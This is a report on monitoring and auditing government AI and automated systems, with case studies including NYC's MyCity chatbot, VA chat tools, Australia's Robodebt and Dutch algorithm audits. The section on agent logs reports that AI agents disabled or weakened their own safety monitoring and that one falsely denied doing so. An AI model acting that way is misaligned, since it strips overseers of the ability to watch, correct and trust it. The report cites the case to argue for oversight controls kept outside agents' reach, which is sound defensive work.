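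Graders can do very badly at spotting omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify medical answers that left out important information. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90 to 92 percent of all answers, no better than choosing at random. Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only about a quarter of cases. The strongest model in the study was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better.

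The results were much better in *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to a computer break-in. Graders scored the agents' work against set checkpoints, and their scores agreed closely with those of a security expert (kappa 0.94). The comparison used only one expert, but the contrast with the medical study is plausible because it is easier to check whether an agent completed a specified step than to notice what is missing from advice. The benefits office should therefore have its experts list what each type of answer must include, rather than ask the grader whether an answer is complete.

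The grader can also change when its supplier updates it. The office can tell whether a fall in scores comes from the chatbot or the grader if it regularly has the grader re-grade a fixed set of old answers.

### Refusals, complaints and costs

An office can also set alerts on figures that its software already produces. A jump in how often a chatbot says it cannot help may mean that an update has made it too cautious or that it has lost access to some web pages. A sudden fall can be worse, because the chatbot may have started answering questions it should leave to staff. A rise in cost per task may mean that an agent is repeating the same steps.

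Such alerts are quick and cheap, but they miss confident wrong answers. A wrong answer costs no more to produce than a right one, and someone who believes it has no reason to complain. New York City had refusal counts, user ratings and weekly reports for its chatbot but still could not establish how often the chatbot was wrong.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand its rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In late March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told users that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city.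 It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. A daily test of a few dozen basic legal questions would probably have revealed these errors before journalists did.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. One of his advisers compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that made mistakes at first and improved with time. The city could have tested corrections in private and offered only the topics that passed, although real use does reveal problems. Fortune (2024) reported that Los Angeles closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use language models. That approach limits what a chatbot can answer but lets officials check the answers in advance.

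New York instead made its warnings more prominent and told visitors not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot, it replied that it could be used for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot's scope by adding information on general city services, although the chatbot was still officially a beta (trial) version.

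The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. When auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could find summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which suggests that it worked less well for people with limited English. City staff had examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23 of them, including one asking who the mayor was.

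The city and the auditors drew opposite conclusions from the same ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71 percent of the feedback was negative, while the city reported negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of all responses. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. The city's calculation assumes that users were satisfied with every answer they didn't rate. The auditors' figure depends on who chooses to give feedback, and a participant at a NIST workshop warned that often only unhappy people do. Experts could have estimated the error rate by grading 200 randomly chosen answers.

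The city also claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors found that the city had left some questions out of the calculation, and that the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8 and 92.7 percent when all questions were included. At around 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 would not get an answer that the city itself counted as accurate. The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The city replied that it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

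In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of wasteful spending while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' stories and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice.

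New York's staff monitored the chatbot through weekly reports and found faults, but nothing in the audit or the news coverage suggests that the city had set an error rate at which it would restrict the chatbot or switch it off. Its figures covered only questions and ratings, so the city could not tell from them how many businesses had followed bad advice.

### Chat tools in veterans' health care

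Outsiders can test a public chatbot through its web page. Drafting tools inside an agency are harder to monitor because their text ends up in ordinary records under an employee's name. The VA gives its health staff two general chat tools for work with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA's inspector general found that the department could not measure how widely staff used them for clinical work. In an internal app where staff shared instructions for the tools, 79 of 135 entries were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

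The department had not classed either tool as high-impact, so the federal minimum practices, including monitoring, did not apply. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record. The VA did treat another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. It listens to appointments and drafts notes, and staff were using the chat tools for a similar purpose.

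The White House had told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, which gave the leaders a reason for their approach. But the high-impact label depends on how the AI is used, so the VA could have applied the safeguards to clinical notes but not to meeting invitations.

The most worrying finding is about the department's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This does not show that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager investigating a wrong dose might never learn that a chat tool had introduced the error.

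VA OIG first warned of these problems in January 2026, and the department then began work to add AI to its safety reporting. The department also promised rules for clinical use, quality checks and staff training by April 2027. A new category on the reporting form will help only if staff know that AI was involved, so the records need a label showing which tool and version produced the text. The VA has promised "transparency mechanisms" but has not specified such a label.

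### Logs and permissions for agents

An agent needs a more detailed record because it acts as well as writes. For each step, the log should show which tool the agent used, what information it sent and received, which permission it relied on, and whether a person approved the action. It should also record the versions of the model and its instructions. Agents often work across several systems, and if each system keeps its own log, investigators may be unable to put the steps in order. Using the same case number in every log lets them reconstruct the whole sequence.

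The office can use these logs to compare what an agent is allowed to do with what it does. If the change-of-address agent has never needed bank details, the office should remove its access to them. If the agent tries to open them anyway, someone should get an alert the same day.

Logs show that an agent opened a file but not always why, and they can contain so much personal data that privacy law limits who may see them. Long tasks take a lot of time to review, so the office will probably have to check a random sample in full and rely on alerts for the rest.

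An agent's own account of its work cannot replace these records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, and that in one of them the agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and a government office that buys an agent is unlikely to be better able to find one.

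The office should therefore keep the logs, the alerts and the stop control outside the agent's permissions. A separate system should record the agent's actions, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete those records, change the alerts or give itself more access. The staff who can stop the agent should be able to cut off its access to the office's systems without relying on the agent to respond. They should also get an alert if the records stop arriving, because missing records could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of activity.

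## Complaints, appeals and staff as sources of warning

A claimant who is refused because the model counted her pay twice can tell from her payslips that the decision is wrong, perhaps weeks before the office's random checks reveal a fault. The clerk who answers her call may notice too. If the decision stands, she can complain, appeal to a tribunal, write to an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies), go to court or talk to a journalist, but most people will give up along the way.

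### Turning warnings into figures

Complaints help with monitoring only if the office can connect them to a system. Claimants rarely know which software scored them, so staff should use the case number to find the decision in the logs, then record the system, the model's version, the date of the decision and the claimant's reason for objecting. They might then notice, for example, that 30 of the 45 complaints about refusals in May came from people paid through the same company.

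Successful appeals are stronger evidence because someone independent has reviewed the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies used the results of tribunal cases. It recommends quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturns decisions, how many cases settle or are withdrawn, how long cases take and what themes recur. The agencies made especially little use of settled cases. These matter because an agency that concedes its weakest cases before a hearing can have a low overturn rate even if it makes many mistakes.

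Suppose that 10 percent of people appeal when the benefits office wrongly refuses them, that 2 percent appeal when it rightly refuses them, and that the tribunal always reaches the right answer. Before the payroll change, the office would get 52 appeals a month and lose 31 percent of them. Afterwards, it would get 100 a month and lose 64 percent. That is an obvious warning, but it could come late because the office must wait for the tribunal's decisions. The median tribunal case for Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, took 16 weeks. In that time, the faulty model would wrongly refuse more than 2,300 people. The office should therefore count appeals on the day people lodge them and use the overturn rate later as confirmation.

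In this example, the office loses 64 percent of appeals but only 26 percent of its refusals are wrong, so the overturn rate should not be read as an error rate. Each month, 64 people win their appeals, while another 576 who were entitled to the money never appeal.

People who never appeal may be the worst affected, since appealing takes time, documents and confidence. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 people with a permanent address, of whom 20 percent appeal, and 300 homeless people, of whom 2 percent appeal. The office would see 20 successful appeals from the first group and six from the second, and might conclude that few homeless people were wrongly refused. Appeals can alert an office to a fault, but the office needs random checks to compare groups or to conclude that nothing is wrong.

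Overrides, in which staff depart from the system's recommendation, are the quickest signal and the hardest to interpret. If clerks override 2 percent of the model's refusals, the model may be right 98 percent of the time, or the clerks may be agreeing without reading the file. They may also be avoiding overrides because each one requires a long form and a manager's signature. If the rate stayed at 2 percent after the payroll change, when 26 percent of refusals were wrong, the clerks would be missing most of the errors.

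An office can measure how often clerks catch errors, without waiting for a real fault, by adding invented claims with known errors to their queue and counting how many they correct. It should also check a sample of overrides, because clerks sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Clerks' reasons for overrides are also worth recording, because twenty notes in one week that the model counted someone's pay twice would identify the fault more precisely than a drift statistic.

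### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced nearly every kind of warning, but the government continued it for more than four years. The Department of Human Services (DHS) coded a fixed rule and did not use machine learning. The official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found that the rule would stay in place until a person changed it. Monitoring for drift would not have helped, because the rule was wrong from the first day.

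Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight. DHS took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an average income of A$500 a fortnight. The system would then count A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight on benefits.

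The recipient then had to prove otherwise. If the recipient didn't reply or failed to convince DHS, it demanded repayment and added a 10 percent fee, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal that heard these appeals. Previously, compliance officers had reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked employers for records.

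The legal magazine LSJ reported that by late 2016 DHS was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The table lists the main warnings. Most dates come from an official summary of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. The last column gives the time from each warning to 19 November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

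| Date | Warning | What officials did | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November or December 2014 (accounts differ) | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that averaging might not fit the law | DHS continued developing the scheme | About 5 years |
| January 2015 | DSS officials objected to the proposal | DHS removed references to averaging from it | 4 years 10 months |
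| May–June 2015 | About 60 percent of people in a pilot did not respond | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of DHS, but a manager held it back | About 4 years 5 months |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer objected | DHS launched the online version in July | More than 3 years 6 months |
| December 2016 | The tax office raised concerns, and public criticism grew | DHS paused and adjusted the process | 2 years 11 months |
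| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | DHS neither appealed nor stopped | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent DSS draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | DSS never had it finalised or briefed the minister | 15 months |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a recipient had good prospects of winning in court | DHS took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for advice | Nearly 8 months |
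| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law | The minister learned of the advice on 29 October | 8 weeks |

DHS also had evidence in its own files. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand and found that more than 95 percent differed. Compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She wrote again in January 2017, this time to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns.

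Kyrou counted 431 first-level tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, and DHS did not mention the adverse ones in later cases. DHS could therefore follow a ruling in one person's case and carry on as before with everyone else. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against an appeal partly because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted to never reading the March 2017 decision. The rulings also show how few people appeal, since there was about one for every 800 people affected.

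The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017. DSS officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation that DHS had since changed the scheme. The Ombudsman's April report relied heavily on an assurance from the head of DSS that the scheme met legal requirements, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a further section on legality but removed it under pressure from the new head of DHS.

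DHS paused the online process in January 2017 to deal with problems that recipients had met in using it, and resumed after the Ombudsman's report. It improved the process but never resolved whether averaging was lawful, so the scheme's main fault remained.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in it. It found dishonesty, but also great pressure to save money. The government had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings and achieved about A$0.4 billion. The commission's 57 recommendations include better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, a system for identifying important tribunal rulings, a legal duty to assist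 the Ombudsman, and a body to audit automated decisions.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled DSS staff who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

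The government agreed to cancel the debts and repay what it had collected. In June 2021 the court approved the first class-action settlement (Services Australia, 2025), which added A$112 million in compensation. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million (The New Daily, 2026). About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

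### When lawsuits do the detecting

Litigation succeeded after the other warnings had failed. A recipient named Masterton sued in February 2019, and a second, Deanna Amato, sued in June. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt within days, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But it now needed legal advice that it could defend in court, and the Solicitor-General's advice led it to stop averaging nine and a half months after Masterton sued.

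An agency that does not plan its monitoring leaves the people it harms to find the system's faults. They have to suffer a loss, suspect that the system caused it, find a lawyer and persist. Until they win, the system goes on harming other people. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ that Robodebt showed how hard it is to hold automated processes to account through ordinary litigation. He wants a body that actively investigates such systems.

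Robodebt does not clearly support the case for monitoring, however, because DHS had measured the problem in 2014 and continued anyway. It might have disregarded another error statistic too. Courts can order an agency to hand over documents and obey a ruling, but a monitoring team inside the agency cannot. Monitoring can replace lawsuits only if a bad result obliges someone to act and the figures also go to someone with no interest in keeping the system running.

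### How well staff catch a system's mistakes

Governments often promise that a person will review what a system recommends, but this did not help in Robodebt, where the person had to apply an unlawful rule. In 2017 the minister introduced a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, DHS still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations.

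Experiments suggest that officials don't trust algorithms blindly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because their experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory decisions on childcare benefits.

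This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can also trust a human expert too much. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of software that advises on decisions, mostly in health care. In the pooled studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with using no software. At that rate, reviewers who would misjudge 20 of 100 difficult cases on their own would misjudge about 25 after seeing wrong advice.

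Evidence from a real fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. The county's child-protection hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical error produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the caller and the family's records. The benefits office's clerks would have no such information if they saw only the score and the wage feed.

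Reviewers also need time, which some agencies no longer have. Caputo observes that the federal government is reducing its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. In an October 2026 speech, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, argued that keeping a person in the loop is "untenable" because the department lacks the resources after cutbacks (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said AI tools should do the work and report back, provided that agents have minimal privileges and the agency manages risk well and continuously monitors its networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping people in the loop.

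Rojas is right that people can't check every action of software that works much faster than they do, but his safeguards mainly address security. Network monitoring may reveal an agent that opens a forbidden database, but not a model that uses permitted data to refuse a valid claim.

One reply is to have people review only adverse decisions. After the payroll change, the benefits office would have 2,440 refusals a month to review. At half an hour each, that would take about nine clerks, compared with 36 to decide every claim by hand. If the clerks caught 60 percent of the wrongful refusals, the total would fall from 640 to 256. They would miss the model's wrongful approvals, which matter less to claimants but cost public money.

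Another option is to rely on the random checks the office needs for monitoring anyway. The three staff who make 50 checks a week would themselves correct only about 14 wrongful refusals a month, but they would reveal the fault so that the office could fix it for everyone. Sampling does not protect people whose cases are not drawn, so it suits decisions the office can easily reverse. For refusals of income, the office should do both, which would take about a third of the staff it would need to replace the model. An agency that cannot spare that many staff has a reason to limit what it automates.

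### Incident reports

Incident reports alert people outside the agency, but most reporting duties on public bodies concern security and privacy. EU and UK data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads, for example, to the loss or disclosure of data, so 640 wrong refusals by a secure model would not normally count.

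The duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act comes closer, because it also covers breaches of fundamental rights law. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a supplier will normally have to report such an incident within 15 days after it or the public body becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. These deadlines do little to help claimants if nobody has linked their refusals to the model, or if staff have nowhere to record the link. The veterans' department's error-reporting form, for example, had no category for AI.

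Self-reporting is also weak when an agency would rather not know about a problem. Australian agencies already had to report significant legal issues to an office in the Attorney-General's Department. In January 2017 that office asked whether Robodebt raised one. It dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation with DHS's chief lawyer, and never asked DSS, which held the 2014 advice. DHS also failed to report any of the tribunal rulings. Fixed triggers for reporting, such as a set rate of overturned decisions or any ruling that a method is unlawful, would leave less to an agency's judgement.

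Another remedy is to have the tribunal report problems itself. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerge from its cases. The tribunal must also publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Kyrou believes that if these rules had applied earlier, the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017.

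A department can still resist a published ruling. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on the way DSS recalculated debts affected by another method of dividing up income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in October DSS announced it would review those debts according to its own interpretation of the law. This time DSS stated its position publicly, so people with those debts could at least learn that a tribunal had disagreed.

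## Who can give independent assurance, and what it has found

A body that provides assurance can be independent in law but not in practice. Australia's Ombudsman had the legal power to investigate Robodebt, but the departments it was investigating still shaped its conclusions.

Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people use words such as auditing, evaluation and assurance interchangeably but expect different things from them. In the benefits office, monitoring is the weekly check of 50 claims by the office's own staff. In an internal review, a colleague who did not work on the project examines it, as in the review of impact assessments that M-25-21 requires. In an audit, someone compares evidence about the system with stated criteria and gives a formal opinion.

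Certification is a statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that an organisation or product meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not whether its models are accurate.

### Five questions about independence

Bogen rates the independence of assessments as low, medium or high, based on whether the developer or user of a system controls which systems the assessor examines, what the assessor may ask and whether anyone sees the findings. Independence also depends on who pays the assessor and who can dismiss them. An assessor can be independent in one of these respects but not another, so the office should check each separately. The table shows the usual arrangements, although laws and contracts vary.

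| Assessor | Who pays? | Who chooses the scope? | Who controls access? | Who may publish? | Who can dismiss the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house reviewer | The office | The reviewer's manager | The office | The office | The reviewer's manager |
| Internal audit | The office | Head of audit, with an audit committee | The office, under audit rules | The office | Usually the committee or board |
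| Contracted firm | The office | The office, in the contract | The office and the supplier | The office, unless the contract differs | The office |
| Supplier-paid assessor | The supplier | The supplier, within any scheme's rules | The supplier | The supplier or the scheme | The supplier |
| National audit office | Parliament | The audit office | The law, though it may not reach suppliers | The audit office | Parliament or a special procedure |
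| Regulator | Government or fees | The regulator | The law | The regulator, within secrecy rules | Ministers, within legal limits |
| Outside researcher | A university, newsroom or charity | The researcher | The office | The researcher | The researcher's employer |

An in-house reviewer can often get an answer from the data team the same day, but a manager who wants to keep the model can suppress the finding. The office cannot stop outside researchers from publishing, but they may have little to publish unless the office gives them data. Lighthouse Reports could examine Smart Check closely because Amsterdam supplied detailed counts.

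The main weakness of using a contracted firm is that the office decides what to pay for. The firm may also hope for more work. Deloitte reviewed Smart Check for Amsterdam and the penalty system for job seekers in Australia, and it runs benefits software for US states. This doesn't show that its reviews were biased, but departments should ask reviewers what else they sell to government.

The right to publish matters even when a reviewer has good access to evidence. The watchdog that accepted DWP's safeguards for EU citizens had seen classified evidence, so nobody outside government can check its reasoning.

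### The steps of an engagement

Suppose an auditor examines the benefits office's model after the payroll change. The supplier says the model is accurate, which is too vague to test, so the auditor first turns this into a statement that evidence could disprove: "In June, version 4.2 refused no more than 3 percent of valid claims."

The auditor then sets the criteria, including what counts as a wrongful refusal, what evidence settles the right answer and how certain the auditor has to be. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide before a test which results would cause concern, and that they disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. If the office sees a result of 8 percent before the criteria are set, it may decide that 8 percent is acceptable.

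The auditor next asks for the June logs, permission to contact claimants and employers, and a copy of the model. The auditor also compares the logs with payment records to check that nobody has left out awkward cases, which would make the sample unreliable.

To test the supplier's statement, the auditor draws 500 of June's 10,000 claims at random and works out the right answer for each from payslips. About 400 of the 500 will be valid. If the model wrongly refused 32 of the valid claims, the estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 11 percent, and the supplier's statement is false.

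Confirming such an assertion takes much more evidence than refuting it. With 400 valid claims, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 3 percent only if it found six errors or fewer. A model that still had its launch rate of 2 percent would produce eight errors on average and would fail this test about two times in three. For an 80 percent chance of confirming that such a model met the limit, the auditor would need about 1,600 valid claims, and therefore a sample of 2,000, which would take 4,000 hours to review at two hours a claim.

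An auditor has less checking to do if the office already monitors its model well. Checking 50 random claims a week produces about 2,600 verified outcomes a year. An auditor assessing the whole year could repeat a random 200 of those checks to see whether the office's staff had reached the right answers. If they nearly always had, the auditor could rely on most of the rest.

Auditors should state how much confidence their opinion deserves. They distinguish "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that a claim is true, from "limited assurance", which means only that they did less extensive work and found no sign that the claim was false. A minister who reads "we found no evidence of error" needs to know which level of assurance the auditor meant. If auditors cannot get enough evidence for either level, they should decline to give an opinion.

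Finally, the auditor returns after the supplier has corrected the fault and tests a new sample of claims decided since then, because a letter promising a correction is not enough. The auditor should also check whether the office has reopened the earlier refusals, since correcting the model does not reverse them.

### How access limits the opinion

| Access | What the auditor can do | Strongest opinion this supports |
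|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit invented claims or collect refusal letters | The model made these particular mistakes |
| Logs and data | Draw a random sample and establish the right answers | The model wrongly refuses about 8 percent of valid claims |
| Model and staff | Rerun refused claims with corrected wages, and question clerks and engineers | It does so mainly because it counts some pay twice, and clerks rarely notice |

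Journalists who tested New York's MyCity chatbot could see only its outputs. They could prove that it gave illegal advice, but not how often real users received it. An auditor with logs can measure the error rate but may be unable to tell whether the errors came from the model or from the wage data fed into it. An auditor who can rerun the model can change one input at a time and see which decisions change.

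In an assurance review, staff matter as much as the model. The logs might record that a clerk approved every refusal within 20 seconds, and an interview could reveal whether the clerk was careless, had too little time or had no way to see the underlying file.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable AI models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. A government office that builds its system on such a model therefore cannot yet buy complete assurance about the model. The office can still get good evidence on whether it decides claims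 correctly.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, began with a general study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The study concluded that the algorithms examined were not "black boxes" and that auditors could analyse them, and it recommended continuous monitoring. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article about the project for other audit offices, the algorithms in use were mostly simple. The study's conclusion may not hold for language models, and the study also noted that quality control becomes more important as algorithms learn with less input from officials.

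The study also produced a set of audit criteria, because the government had no basic requirements of its own. They cover governance, data and model, privacy, IT management and ethics. The full report on the audit that followed, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, prints the criteria in an annex, so agencies can test themselves before the auditors arrive. (Algemene Rekenkamer is the Court's Dutch name.)

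In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the criteria to nine algorithms in use, each from a different organisation. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. Of the three that passed, one decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to registration numbers, and the third checks benefit payments (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

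Three organisations failed on several counts. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The other three algorithms that failed, including those for housing benefit and state pensions, fell short on IT controls such as knowing who had access. An algorithm with weak IT controls can still make correct decisions, but nobody could be sure that it would keep doing so.

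The Court picked algorithms with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse, so the six failures do not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. The minister for digital affairs quickly promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings, but the Court called the replies of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with that promise.

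The Court has since made algorithms part of its annual audits. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, 2025) records the Court's answers to a parliamentary committee and names three risk models the Court examined that year. They belonged to the benefits service, the tax office and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit. Only UWV's model was in the public algorithm register at the time of the audit, though the tax office added its own later.

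UWV uses a model to select new claims from people who may be to blame for losing their jobs. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* tested the model against 55 risks and found that UWV controlled most of them well. Staff found culpable unemployment in 17 percent of the claims the model selected, compared with 5.5 percent of a random sample, though this comparison depends on staff examining both groups equally thoroughly. Checking every claim would take the equivalent of 1,600 full-time staff, so the model is useful, but about five in six of the people it selects turn out not to be at fault.

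An auditor would consider the remaining faults serious. UWV had not properly separated the roles of the people who administered the model or controlled changes to it, so someone could alter it without authorisation or without anyone noticing. UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex but not yet by race or nationality, though it had begun a pilot to find out how to do so. It also breached privacy law by not telling claimants directly that it was processing their data in this way.

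In 2026 the Court audited the police again, this time examining iTrechter, software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns linked to crime. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covered its use by a team that works on motorways and other main routes. The police controlled most of the 48 risks at least partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never done the legally required data protection assessment, and they had been trying to replace the ageing software for five years.

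The team also did not record what happened after the software flagged a car, so nobody could say how many alerts officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything. UWV had kept a random sample, which allowed the Court to report that UWV's model was three times as effective as chance, but the Court could give no such figure for iTrechter. An auditor can collect new evidence, but if an office has never monitored its system, it may be too late to establish how well the system worked in the past.

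In the vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Court told parliament that the police could not always demonstrate that the software was secure, because parts of it were outdated. It said it had not examined whether the cameras complied with privacy law. It also reported that about half the profiles it examined lacked an explicit explanation of why the personal data were necessary, and that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. The police had been criticised four years earlier for not checking a different system for bias, so the first audit does not seem to have changed their practice generally.

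Audits of individual systems cannot cover a whole government. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that 120 were in regular use, that about half of the 433 had not had a proper risk assessment, and that only 5 percent were in the public register. At three audits a year, the Court would take 40 years to audit each of the 120 systems in regular use once.

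### What audit offices elsewhere examined

Like GAO in its review of the Homeland Security inventory, other audit offices have often examined how agencies manage AI instead of measuring what their systems do. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found that the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI were partly effective, and that it had not completed data ethics assessments for 74 percent of its AI models in use. These findings are strong evidence of weak management, but the models could still have been accurate.

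New York City's auditors tested the MyCity chatbot directly instead of relying on the city's own accuracy figure. Such a test can show that a system's results are wrong. Auditors can also examine how a department manages all its AI systems, and may find, for example, that nobody is checking 50 of them. An audit office with limited staff could start with this broader review and then test two or three of the riskiest systems on real cases.

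### When the assessed company pays

The US government's experience with cloud security shows how assurance can go wrong when the supplier pays for it. That experience did not involve AI, but agencies now buy much of their AI as a cloud service. To sell cloud services to federal agencies, a company goes through a programme called FedRAMP. The company pays an approved firm to assess the service, and government reviewers then examine the results.

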